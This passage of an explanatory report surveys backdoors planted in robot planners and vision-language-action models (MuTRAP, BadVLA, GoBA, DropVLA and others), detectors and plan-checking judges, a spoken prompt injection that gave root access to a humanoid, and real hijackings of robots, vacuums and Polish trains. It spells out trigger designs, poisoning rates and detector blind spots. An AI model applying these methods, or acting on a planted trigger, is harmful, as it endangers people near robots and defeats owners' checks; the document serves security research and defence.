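On numbers alone, the counter-argument is convincing unless a backdoor is both widespread and frequently active. It is weaker on severity, because ordinary bias may mostly affect minor choices, such as whom a hotel robot helps first, while an attacker can wait for a choice that matters. Some of the same work would help manufacturers with both problems. If they cut the ordinary rate of wrongful stops in the security example from 10% to 1%, the probability that a given wrongful stop resulted from tampering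 would rise from 0.9% to about 8%, and tampering would be much harder to hide.

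## Household robots and robot arms with a planted trigger

A robot may treat people unequally because of a bias in its model, but bias is a much less likely explanation when a household robot cuts a hand instead of an apple. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University built such a robot by planting a backdoor in its planner, the language model that turns a request into a list of steps. They ran one of the harmful plans on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. The robotics conference IROS accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting.

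### A request for an apple

The researchers attacked a setup in which many robots share one language model on a central server. Each robot adapts the model to its own job with a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors (64 in this study) that the software places in front of every request. Training changes the soft prompt but not the shared model.

The attacker either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or gets access to its training. Checking the shared model for tampering would find nothing. A developer can read poisoned in-context examples, but a soft prompt is only numbers, so nobody can spot tampering by reading it.

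The trigger is a made-up word added to the request. Without it, the planner produces ordinary household plans. In the demonstration, someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The plan began sensibly, with finding the apple and putting it on a cutting board, but the next steps were to pick up the knife and cut the hand. An industrial arm on a Segway base carried out the plan on a table with toy fruit.

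Al Nahian and colleagues present this as a demonstration that a real robot can execute such plans, and they do not report how many trials they ran. The demonstration also depended on a cutting routine that accepted a hand as its target. A manufacturer could prevent this by limiting the routine to food, regardless of the planner's output.

The success rates come from written plans. The researchers trained seven open models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 household activities, and poisoned copies of 10% of the data with each of two trigger words. Attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100%, while the models stayed free of harmful steps in at least 99.4% of cases without a trigger. But the success rate is an average over steps:

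attack success rate = harmful steps that appear in the plans / (m × n)

Here m is the number of steps in the attacker's plan and n is the number of requests with a trigger. The attacker's plan had three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut the hand. A plan that stopped after the second step would score 67% but injure nobody. This makes little difference here, because even if every missing step in the worst result was the cut, about 92% of the plans would still include it.

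A backdoored planner can also have several triggers with different effects. In one test, one word led to the knife plan and another to a plan that put a cat on a lit stove, each with a success rate of 99.1%. But more triggers can make a backdoor less selective. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large with ten triggers chosen in the conventional way, other words in the same position set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, so an unfamiliar brand name at the end of a request might be enough to activate it. Choosing the triggers by optimisation reduced that rate to 2.5%.

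To see whether owners would notice the backdoor, Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six ordinary tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. The average success rate rose slightly after poisoning in all five models they tested, for example from 68.8% to 70.7% for Llama 2. Success on some individual tasks changed much more. Llama 2's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. With 65 to 128 samples per task, these changes are too large to be sampling error. They probably reflect differences between training runs, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of the poison itself.

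The attacker's gain is less obvious. Nobody says a made-up word by accident, so someone has to speak it to the robot or insert it into the request. A person with that access could try asking the robot to cut the hand. The backdoor helps if the model would refuse an open request, or if someone reading the requests would notice it. It would also let an attacker cause a complicated harm with one word. Avoiding a refusal matters more with a current model that has safety training than with GPT-2 Large, which has none. The researchers did not test any proprietary models.

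### A second model that checks the plan

The instruction to cut a hand appears in the plan in plain words, so another model could read it and stop the robot. Much of the same team developed such a defence in *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which compared three versions. In the simplest, a language model judges the whole plan using a description of everything in the home. The second removes objects that the plan doesn't use from the description.

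PROTEA itself, the third version, also checks the plan one step at a time. After each step that the judge accepts, another call to a language model updates a record of each object's location and state. This record matters when danger builds up over several steps. If a robot pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, no single step looks like poisoning, and many harmless steps may come between them.

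The researchers tested this on plans they had altered themselves. They started from 750 harmless VirtualHome plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The harmful steps were together at the start or end of the plan in the easy cases, and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones.

Altaweel and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged. The table gives both as percentages for three of the six judges.

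| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 94.6 |

For these judges, the more elaborate method was clearly worse. It caught no more harmful plans, apart from a difference of 0.1 points for one judge, and it raised many more false alarms. The number of false alarms for each harmful plan in the test is

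recall × (1 − precision) / precision

which for Grok-3-mini rises from 0.07 to 0.43. If the test contained as many harmless plans as harmful ones, the step-by-step check would have stopped 43% of the harmless ones. An owner would switch it off within a day.

Many of the false alarms came from steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a rubbish bin. Judges also flagged wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as dangerous. Altaweel and colleagues think that models that reason step by step "overthink" when they see one action at a time. That may be right for Grok-3-mini, but GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

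When the three weaker judges read whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B found 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 8x22B found 53.2% and Phi-4 found 50.7%. Their recall was even lower when the harmful steps were scattered. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and checking the plans step by step raised it further. A manufacturer would probably do better to use a stronger judge that reads the whole plan.

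All the judges had the most trouble with the loss of important things, such as keys, wallets and phones. The simulated ProgPrompt robot caused this kind of harm when it threw away a phone. Throwing something away is a normal household action, so the judge has to work out that this particular object matters to someone.

None of this measures how well PROTEA would stop MuTRAP. The test plans did not come from a backdoored planner, and their six categories of harm (fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost items and poisoning) don't include cutting a person. A judge would probably notice a plan to cut a hand, since spotting the danger needs no reasoning across distant steps, but the attacker could choose a slower, less obvious kind of harm.

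### Robot arms with no plan to read

A judge of this kind has nothing to read when a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm. Most of the research on VLA backdoors uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm picks up and moves objects, and OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) distinguishes attacks that only disrupt the robot's movement, attacks that redirect it to the attacker's goal, and attacks in which a small error grows over time. Looking more closely at what the arm does helps in judging harm.

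The crudest attack makes the arm fail at its task. In *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains the model so that images containing the trigger produce an internal representation far from the normal one, and the arm drifts away from its task. The paper mainly considers customers who pay another company to train their model, since that company controls the whole training process. The attacker can't choose where the arm will go, which limits deliberate harm but also makes the result hard to predict. An arm that drifts while holding a hot pan could injure someone even if the attacker didn't intend it.

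In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe GoBA, an attack that uses an ordinary-looking physical object as the trigger. When the trigger is in view, the robot arm still works competently, but it pursues the attacker's choice of object or goal instead of the one in the instruction. The attacker only has to get altered demonstrations into the training data and needs no access to the model afterwards. GoBA could be more dangerous than BadVLA because every movement looks purposeful, so someone watching the arm might assume that it had misunderstood the request.

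Li and colleagues introduced BackdoorVLA, which makes the arm carry out a longer sequence of movements that the attacker chose in advance. *BEAT*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies a similar attack to agents that plan from images. Once the agent sees a certain object, it keeps following the attacker's multi-step policy. Objects are harder to plant as triggers than words because they look different from every angle and in different light.

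In *TrapVLA* (2026), a phrase in the instruction makes the robot fail in a specific way the attacker has chosen. The failure may differ from the correct movement at only a few moments, so a model can easily fail to learn it. The researchers therefore train the model directly on the difference between the two movements. They report that this worked for several kinds of failure and several VLAs, with little loss in ordinary performance. A carefully chosen failure could look like an ordinary mistake, and an investigator would have trouble telling the two apart, as with planted and ordinary bias.

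*TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect such attacks, tested three of them on the same version of OpenVLA and the same benchmark, so it allows a fairer comparison than the original papers. The benchmark, LIBERO-10, is a set of ten long tasks. With the trigger present, the arm completed 0.4% of its tasks under GoBA, none under BadVLA and none under DropVLA, an attack on the gripper. After the researchers trained the backdoors out, the same models completed 92% to 96% of the tasks with the trigger still in view, so the backdoors caused almost all the failures. This is much stronger evidence than the JetBot's driving trials, where the car often failed without any attack.

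### A gripper that opens on cue

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that targets one actuator, the gripper, so that the arm drops whatever it is holding. They also tried the attack on a real arm. The detection study gives a robot suddenly dropping a knife as an example of the danger.

Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations of ten tasks from another LIBERO collection. They added a small coloured mark to the camera images in some demonstrations and changed the gripper command from closed to open after the mark appeared. In tests, the mark appeared when the arm lifted an object above a certain height. They counted the attack as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

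The attack succeeded in 99.7% of trials with 5% of the demonstrations poisoned, and in 98.7% with 0.31% poisoned. Since 0.31% of the 432 demonstrations is about 1.3, the attacker needed to alter only one or two. Anyone checking a random sample of the training data would almost certainly miss them.

In a separate test of 200 trials with the mark removed, the gripper never opened as the attacker wanted, although the true rate could be as high as 1.9%. The poisoned models kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's success on ordinary tasks, so an owner comparing the two versions would see no useful difference.

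A phrase in the instruction was a much less reliable trigger. It worked every time at the 5% poisoning rate, but at 0.31% it worked 31% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 53 points over three training runs. A spread that wide means that the same poisoned data produced a backdoor that worked almost every time in one run and hardly ever in the others.

The visual trigger's success depended heavily on its position. Changing its shape, size or transparency made no difference, but moving it to the centre of the image cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. In the bottom right corner, the rate was 85.5%. The model had learned to react to a mark in one place, presumably because the mark never appeared anywhere else in its training data.

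This weakness showed in tests on a physical Franka arm with seven joints, which ran a different VLA, π0-fast. The researchers poisoned 4% of the training demonstrations and used a small cube on the table as the trigger. The cube stayed still, but its position in the image changed as the arm and camera moved. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials across three tasks, with a 95% interval of 15% to 26%.

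Xu and colleagues do not report how often the arm dropped things without the cube in view. Robot arms sometimes drop things anyway, so the backdoor's own contribution may be lower than 20%. But an attacker could probably raise the rate considerably by putting the cube in several places during training, which the researchers mention as future work. It therefore seems unwise to rely on the fall from 99% to 20% as protection.

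The reported reaction time of 7 to 9 milliseconds is in simulated time, which does not advance while the model computes its next movement. A real arm would take longer to react, but a person with a hand under the load would still hardly have time to notice.

The backdoor also worked on tasks that were not used in training. On another LIBERO collection, the gripper opened in 96.3% of trials that reached the point where the trigger could appear. Only 134 of the 200 trials got that far, because the arm often failed to lift the object. Across all 200, the rate was about 65%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone standing next to the robot, because the arm can't drop an object it never lifted.

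The best countermeasure Xu and colleagues propose is a simple check outside the model, though they have not tested it. Before the gripper opens, separate software could check whether the force on the fingers and the position of the arm make sense for a release. If the arm is holding something heavy half a metre above the table, the software would delay the command or choose a safer movement. This would also prevent accidental drops, but it could interfere with tasks that require the robot to let go in unusual places, such as handing something to a person.

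### How close this comes to a disabled motor

Unlike the JetBot attack, none of these attacks switches off a motor. A VLA like OpenVLA outputs only movements and a gripper command, with no value that means "off", so the attacker can only choose bad movements from the normal range.

Among the backdoors, DropVLA comes closest to disabling a motor. The gripper's motor still works, but the owner can't use the gripper to hold anything while the trigger is in view. In the detection study's version of the attack, the arm repeatedly tried and failed to grasp objects. The effect is much like that of a broken gripper, except that the gripper works again when the trigger disappears, so a technician who tests it later will find nothing wrong.

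TrapVLA might get closer still if the attacker chose a failure in which the arm stops moving. An attacker could also try to make the arm press against a table until the arm's protection system shuts it down. Both are guesses about what these methods could do.

FreezeVLA stops the whole arm without a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker can compute a small change to the camera image that makes an untampered VLA ignore its instructions and stay still. Because the attacker doesn't have to alter the training data or the model's weights, checking where a model came from or cleaning its training data wouldn't prevent the attack.

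FreezeVLA requires the attacker to show the model altered images while the robot is working, unlike a backdoor that reacts to an ordinary object. Supplying these images can be difficult in a private home, but is much easier if the robot sends its camera images over a network that the attacker controls.

A frozen arm is also less dangerous than an open gripper in most kitchens, because its motors can keep holding the arm and its load in place, whereas DropVLA lets the load fall. Freezing is more dangerous when safety depends on the robot finishing a movement, such as taking a pan off a hot stove. A robot that stands still could start a fire, and one that drops the pan could scald someone.

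### Detecting a backdoor while the arm moves

Since there is no plan to read, a detector has to examine the model's internal activity. The one in *TMT* learns what this activity looks like during harmless runs and raises an alarm when the activity differs too much from that. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model, but does need trustworthy recordings of the robot at work and access to the model's internal activity. A customer who rents a VLA over the internet may not have that access.

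The detector makes two checks each time the model computes new movements. The first concerns the model's input, after conversion into an array X of N vectors with d numbers each. The researchers mix harmless inputs with random noise ε and train a small network f to predict ε − X from the mixture. The noise averages zero, so when the network receives an input without any noise, its best prediction is −X. Adding the input and the prediction should then give almost nothing:

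s = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (N × d)

A high score means the network doesn't recognise this kind of input. The network also receives a summary of the previous input, so it can account for how the scene is changing.

The second check examines how the VLA processes the input through its many layers. Another network learns to predict how the numbers change from one layer to the next, and its prediction will be wrong if a trigger makes them change in an unusual way. A suspicious result from either check can raise the alarm.

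Unfamiliar tasks are the hardest test because, like a trigger, they produce unfamiliar activity. The researchers trained the detector on harmless runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on other tasks. The table compares this with training on harmless runs of all the tasks. A false alarm means at least one alarm during a run without a trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Detected, known tasks | False alarms, known tasks |
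|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100 | 0.6 | 100 | 1.6 |
| GoBA | 83.4 | 8.6 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| DropVLA | 73.6 | 0 | 100 | 1.3 |

These results for GoBA and DropVLA are far better than those of the ten other methods on new tasks. The next best detector for DropVLA found 26% of the attacks. The next best for GoBA found 43%, but it was no better than guessing because it also raised false alarms in 43% of harmless runs. Two of the other methods also caught every BadVLA attack, but they found only 18% and 15% of the GoBA attacks. BadVLA's disrupted movements may be easier to recognise than GoBA's purposeful ones.

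Still, one harmless run in twelve set off an alarm in the GoBA test. If a robot met the trigger in one run out of a thousand, the detector would raise about 86 false alarms and 0.83 real ones per thousand runs, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A household would soon ignore the alarms. A factory might tolerate them if each one only caused a short pause.

Setting the alarm threshold is a large part of the problem. In the DropVLA test, the detector scored every attacked run higher than every harmless one, but it still missed 26% of the attacks because the threshold was too high. The researchers had to set the threshold using harmless runs of the tasks they knew, and a defender would have to do the same.

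The result on new tasks also depends on the detector's earlier exposure to the attack. The second check monitors only one pair of layers, which the detector selects after the first check flags a suspicious run on a familiar task. In the DropVLA test, the first check alone caught only 15.2% of attacks on new tasks. If the trigger first appears during an unfamiliar task, the detector may not yet be monitoring the right layers, and the backdoor could cause an accident before it is detected.

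A detected attack may still do damage, because the study counts an attack as detected if the alarm goes off at any point in the run. The alarm came at once for BadVLA and almost at once for GoBA, but for DropVLA it took an average of 5.7 further calls to the model, by which time the gripper may well have opened. Xu and colleagues propose a software check on the gripper that would act before the release and wouldn't have to recognise an attack.

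In a test on a physical arm, the researchers trained the detector on two tasks and tried it on two others, using GoBA and the VLA π0.5. It caught every attack without a false alarm. The published percentages fit 60 runs of each kind, which would put the true detection rate at 94% or more and the false alarm rate at 6% or less. But RND, a much simpler method that used only the robot's state, also scored perfectly, though it had found fewer than 1% of attacks in the simulated GoBA test. The attack on the physical arm was probably unusually easy to recognise from the arm's movements, so this test gives little evidence of how the detector would perform in harder cases.

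The researchers also tried to remove the backdoors, and this is how the arms came to complete over 92% of their tasks with the trigger in view. They kept a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher and trained a second copy to imitate what the teacher did when there was no trigger. The second copy minimises

‖π′(o) − π(o)‖² + ‖π′(õ) − π(o)‖²

π is the teacher, π′ is the copy in training, o is a normal view of the scene and õ is the same view with the trigger added. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second trains the copy to act as if the trigger weren't there. Success on tasks without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 points.

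This requires pictures of the scene with the trigger in it, so the defender has to find the trigger first. The detector could help if the robot saved its camera images and instructions whenever an alarm went off. An investigator could then compare the records from several alarms and look for an object or phrase they had in common. The search would be slow with a hundred false alarms for every real one.

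## Hijacked robots and locked trains outside the laboratory

The robot arms that dropped objects or pursued an attacker's goal ran on models that researchers had deliberately poisoned. Robots and trains sold to customers have also come under hostile or hidden control, though the cases differ widely in what they prove. Security researchers have taken over humanoid robots to show that it can be done. In 2024, unknown intruders took over robot vacuums in American homes and used them to abuse the residents. In Poland, hidden code stopped passenger trains, and the specialists who found it concluded that someone had put it there on purpose. The manufacturer denies doing so.

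### Control over a humanoid's motors

Many of the published takeovers involve robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots mainly because they are available and affordable. The number of takeovers therefore doesn't show that these robots are the least secure on the market.

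On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. It affects the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. These models all have the flaw because they share firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw's entry in a Spanish catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

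An attacker within Bluetooth range gains root access, which means full control of the robot's computer. But the program that Makris and Finisterre published as proof only restarts the robot. Even a restart might make a humanoid fall, though IEEE Spectrum does not report a test of this.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Qu Shipei, of the security firm Darknavy, took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute in front of a reporter. The robot stopped responding to its own controller and then, on Qu's command, rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. His colleague Xiao Xuangan explained that attackers first take control remotely, then bypass the official controller and command the motors directly. Any limit set only in the official controller would therefore not apply. Darknavy also took over a four-legged robot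 from another Chinese company, Deep Robotics, within an hour.

At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, researchers took over a humanoid robot by speaking to it. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, which relays press reports, the robot then walked up to a mannequin on the stage and struck it. The demonstration shows that a hijacked robot can find and hit a roughly human-shaped target under controlled conditions, but without a measurement of the force, it is unclear what the blow would do to a person.

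The most detailed evidence on a single model came in August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme disclosed two sets of flaws in the G1 EDU, the version of Unitree's humanoid for research and teaching. INCIBE's official records, *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), both dated 27 August, rate the severity as high. Either set gives an attacker root access to what Unitree calls the locomotion PC. The Russian security magazine Xakep notes that this computer controls the motors as well as the camera and speaker, so an attacker who controls it effectively controls the whole robot. One attack starts over Bluetooth, which requires the attacker to be nearby, and the other starts over a network connection.

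Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. That would be a very small sample for a backdoor in a trained model, but it is much better evidence for a software flaw, because every robot with the same firmware runs the same faulty code. The number of robots matters more for physical questions, such as how often a Bluetooth connection fails in a crowded room.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's list of what an attacker could do with this access, which includes switching off collision detection and tampering with the robot's movement. A G1 weighs about 90 pounds, or 41 kilograms. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, its energy of motion is

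½ × 41 × 1.5² ≈ 46 joules

or about as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from a little over 90 centimetres. That could break a toe or knock over a small child. Paganini does not report that Laflamme made a robot hit anything, so this part of the risk is an inference from the access he gained.

All of these takeovers were demonstrations by researchers. Rescana, a security company, knew of no criminal group or state that had used the 2026 flaws when it wrote about them, although it warned of active exploitation in its headline.

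### From one robot to the next

A hijacked robot has its own radio, so it can attack other robots nearby. Makris and Finisterre said that UniPwn could spread from robot to robot and create an army of them, but the proof they published did not include this ability. At GEEKCon, the first humanoid passed the attack to a second robot that had no network connection, and the researchers controlled the second robot within minutes. Laflamme also made one G1 attack another in the same room.

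In both tests, then, the attack spread from one robot to one other. Whether it would travel through a whole fleet depends on how many new robots each hijacked robot takes over on average:

R = k × q

Here k is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range of a hijacked one, and q is its chance of taking over each of them. The attack grows only while R is above 1. In a household with a single robot, k is zero unless a neighbour owns one too. In a laboratory with ten robots in one room, k starts at 9, and even a q of 20% gives an R of 1.8. The published tests confirm that q is above zero, but they used only two robots in a room, which is too few to estimate it.

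Most robots today are probably too far apart for this to matter. It could matter in a warehouse or university that buys dozens of the same model, where the robots are close together and all likely to run the same firmware.

### Repairs that came late or not at all

Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, and the pair published their findings in September. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. Makris was particularly concerned about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun to test a Go2. He said they ignored his attempts to warn them before publication.

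Unitree handled Laflamme's report better. It paid him $5,000 and changed its cloud service in July 2026 so that a stranger could no longer use an ordinary account to obtain the key to somebody else's G1. But the underlying faults are in the robot's firmware, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Xakep adds that a key obtained before July would still work, so a robot whose key an attacker already has may remain exposed.

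heise online's *39C3* reports on a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, where the Darknavy team showed that it could take over a G1 through another flaw, in the radio link to its handheld remote control. Unitree replied that it could fix this flaw only in the next generation of hardware, so G1s already sold would remain vulnerable.

Unitree's update security also matters for hidden triggers, because Liu and colleagues assumed that the malicious function in their JetBot attack would arrive in an update. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) makes that assumption more plausible. The key that protects Unitree's firmware updates is available to anyone who looks for it, so an outsider could alter an update and the robot might still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect all the company's products as of 26 February 2026. However, nobody had then published a way to get an altered package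 into the update process, which an attacker would need to reach other people's robots.

### A punch on a codeword

The demonstration closest to a backdoor was in the same Hamburg talk. Unitree sells a cheaper version of the G1 whose software blocks certain complex movements. The researchers spent two weeks taking apart the program that protects the robot's motion control, then altered the firmware. This unlocked the blocked movements and let them add dangerous ones. In a demonstration, the robot threw powerful punches at a test dummy when it received a codeword.

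The researchers put this behaviour into ordinary firmware rather than poisoning a model, although from the outside it looks just like a planted trigger. heise online does not report the number of trials or whether the robot ever punched without the codeword, so its success and false activation rates can't be compared with those of the laboratory attacks. As with the JetBot, someone who can already install code on the robot has little need to poison its model.

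The researchers also attacked the G1's language model, which interprets spoken commands and turns them into actions. They used carefully chosen sentences to make the model run system commands with root access. This was prompt injection rather than a backdoor, because the model had no dormant behaviour for the sentences to trigger. The attack exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions and the access Unitree had given it. If the model could only have chosen from a short list of movements, misleading it would have been far less useful to the attackers.

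Someone who gained root access by talking to a robot, even a visitor left alone with it, might be able to install altered software that a later word or event would activate. heise online describes the spoken takeover and the punches triggered by a codeword as separate demonstrations, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could combine them.

### Nearly 7,000 vacuums behind one credential

Bluetooth attacks require a person or another robot nearby, but a fault in a manufacturer's cloud service can expose every robot connected to it. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, discovered such a fault when he tried to use a video game controller to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum that costs about $2,000. He wrote an app with the help of an AI coding assistant and extracted the credential that identified him to DJI's servers as the vacuum's owner.

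According to Popular Science, the same credential gave him access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live camera images, listen through microphones and see maps of people's homes. Popular Science does not report that he could drive the other vacuums, though this may have been possible because the servers treated him as the owner of those vacuums.

Azdoufal did not misuse the access and took his findings to *The Verge*, a technology news site, which contacted DJI. The company says it had already found the problem in an internal review in late January 2026. It fixed the problem with updates on 8 and 10 February, and owners did not have to do anything.

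Because the Romo vacuums relied on a central server, one mistake there exposed customers around the world, but DJI could also protect them all within days by fixing it. Attackers can exploit the G1's radio flaw only on robots within range, but Unitree cannot remove the flaw remotely. A manufacturer could replace a poisoned planner on a central server as quickly as DJI fixed its mistake, but only after someone noticed that the planner was at fault, which ordinary tests would not reveal. DJI's engineers had a definite error to look for, since the server failed to check who owned which vacuum.

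### Racial slurs through a vacuum cleaner

Nobody is known to have misused the Romo fault. But ABC News in Australia reported that intruders took over at least three units of another robot vacuum, the Ecovacs Deebot X2, in the United States within about a week in May 2024, as Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* recounts.

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard noises from his Deebot robot vacuum that sounded like a broken radio signal. He saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum, but it began to move again, and a voice shouted racial slurs from its speaker in front of his family. Another Deebot chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while someone shouted abuse through it. Five days later, a third in El Paso, Texas, broadcast racial slurs at its owners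 until they unplugged it.

Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets* adds that nobody knows how many vacuums the intruders reached. The three known cases are those in which the intruders made noise. Swenson was almost grateful for the noise, because his vacuum had been on the same floor as the bathroom where his children showered, and a quiet intruder could have watched them for months.

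Ecovacs told ABC that it had no evidence that anyone had obtained usernames and passwords by breaching its systems. It had seen about 90 times the usual number of login attempts, all from one device and location, and had blocked the address. The company regarded this as credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites in case people have reused them.

That may explain how the intruders got into the accounts, but not how they reached the camera and remote control, which a four-digit PIN was supposed to protect even from someone who had the password. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* notes that Ecovacs's servers did not check the PIN, so a person with modest technical skill could get around it. Researchers had reported this to the company in 2023. Swenson's new password also failed to keep the intruder out, perhaps because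 the intruder was still logged in or had another way in.

The company said it had fixed the PIN problem and promised another security update for November 2024, half a year after the attacks. ABC's sources considered the first fix insufficient. In August 2024, when researchers described other ways to hijack Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth, the company had said that users did not "need to worry excessively".

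The Deebot case is a confirmed malicious incident in which a robot moved against its owner's wishes and produced racist abuse. The abuse came from a person at the controls, who could have shouted the same words through a baby monitor. It was not generated by the vacuum's software, unlike the discriminatory output of the altered selection step that highlighted only white people in a photograph. Swenson suspected that teenagers were jumping from one device to the next. If so, the intruders may not have known who lived in the homes.

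Databases of AI incidents nevertheless include the robot vacuum hack. The AI Incident Database's *Hacked robot vacuums hurl racial slurs at shocked owners* (2024) is part of the record of Incident 842. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) classifies the hack as an AI incident because the vacuum uses AI to navigate and intruders exploited its security flaws to cause real harm. That definition is defensible for a database that tracks harm involving AI products, but anyone who counts entries to find out how often AI models discriminate, or how often attackers corrupt them, will include cases in which the model was not at fault.

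### Trains that would not start after maintenance

In the Polish case, the unwanted behaviour was already in the train's software. The Polish manufacturer Newag builds the Impuls, an electric passenger train that several regional railways use. For years, some of these trains broke down for no apparent reason, often after maintenance at workshops Newag did not own.

According to Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), the dispute centres on four Impuls trains that Lower Silesian Railways had sent to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). Other operators also had trouble with Impuls trains, so the total number affected was higher. The rail news site RAILTARGET reports that SPS tried to tow away a train that would not move, but the working train stopped as well once the two were coupled. Much the same happened to an Impuls at a workshop in Szczecin.

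With more than half of the trains out of service, Lower Silesian Railways had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty for each day of delay. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists, to find out what the trains' control computers were doing.

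Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the software contained conditions under which a train would lock itself. One was standing still for more than 21 days, which is likely during a major overhaul but rare in normal service. Another was a GPS position inside certain areas that covered independent workshops. Poland's national computer emergency response team considered the findings trustworthy.

The evidence for a lock tied to replaced parts is weaker. Railway News mentions allegations of "parts-pairing" code, which would disable a train after repairs the manufacturer had not authorised, but Woźniak does not mention such a lock.

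Train 31WE-015 had a date-based lock that disabled it from 21 November until 1 December and again from 21 December until 1 January. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. The lock was active for 21 days a year, so an inspector testing the train on a random day would have had a 94% chance of finding nothing wrong. Laboratory backdoors also get past ordinary tests because the tests rarely include the conditions that trigger them.

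The locks were conventional code, not something a model had learned, so the specialists could read them. They unlocked most of the trains by changing settings in the control computer's memory. The calendar lock was part of the program itself, and changing the program would have required new safety certification before the train could carry passengers again, so they left the lock in place on 31WE-015.

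### Could a lock stop a moving train?

The reports describe trains that would not start or that stopped in a workshop. One train stopped after coupling, though it had been working shortly before. Trains couple at very low speed or at a standstill, so this doesn't show that a lock could activate during a journey.

The 21-day condition would normally take effect before departure, since the train must first stand idle for three weeks. The location and calendar conditions might be met in service, if a train passed close to a workshop while carrying passengers or was still running when the date changed. Woźniak does not say whether the code first checked that the train was stationary, so it is unclear whether a moving train would lose power.

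He does describe one effect on moving trains. If a train moved even though it had met the 21-day condition, a separate system showed the driver a warning about copyright infringement, which is much less dangerous than a sudden stop.

If a lock did cut the motors during a journey, the train would normally coast and could still use its brakes. It would most likely end up stranded and block the line, much as a stalled robotaxi blocks a street. The confirmed harms are cancelled services, replacement costs and penalties, and none of these reports mentions an injury.

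### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag denies that it programmed the trains to lock. In April 2024, its spokesperson told Woźniak that the company knew of no such code and that its source code contained no such function. He also passed on a theory that the hackers had caused the trouble by changing software they did not understand. In an earlier statement, the company had suggested that competitors might have tampered with the trains.

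In its own lawsuit, Newag undercuts part of this by stating that Dragon Sector did not install any modified software. That statement helps the company legally because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors in it. Newag argues that Dragon Sector corrected no errors and therefore had no right to decompile the software.

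The admission clears Dragon Sector but doesn't prove that Newag wrote the locks, since a third party could have added them. That party would have needed access to trains belonging to several railways and a reason to single out Newag's competitors in the repair business. Newag's technicians were also able to unlock the trains, and the company has not explained how, beyond citing "diagnostics, verification, and validation". On the published evidence, Newag is by far the most likely source of the locks, though no court has yet found this.

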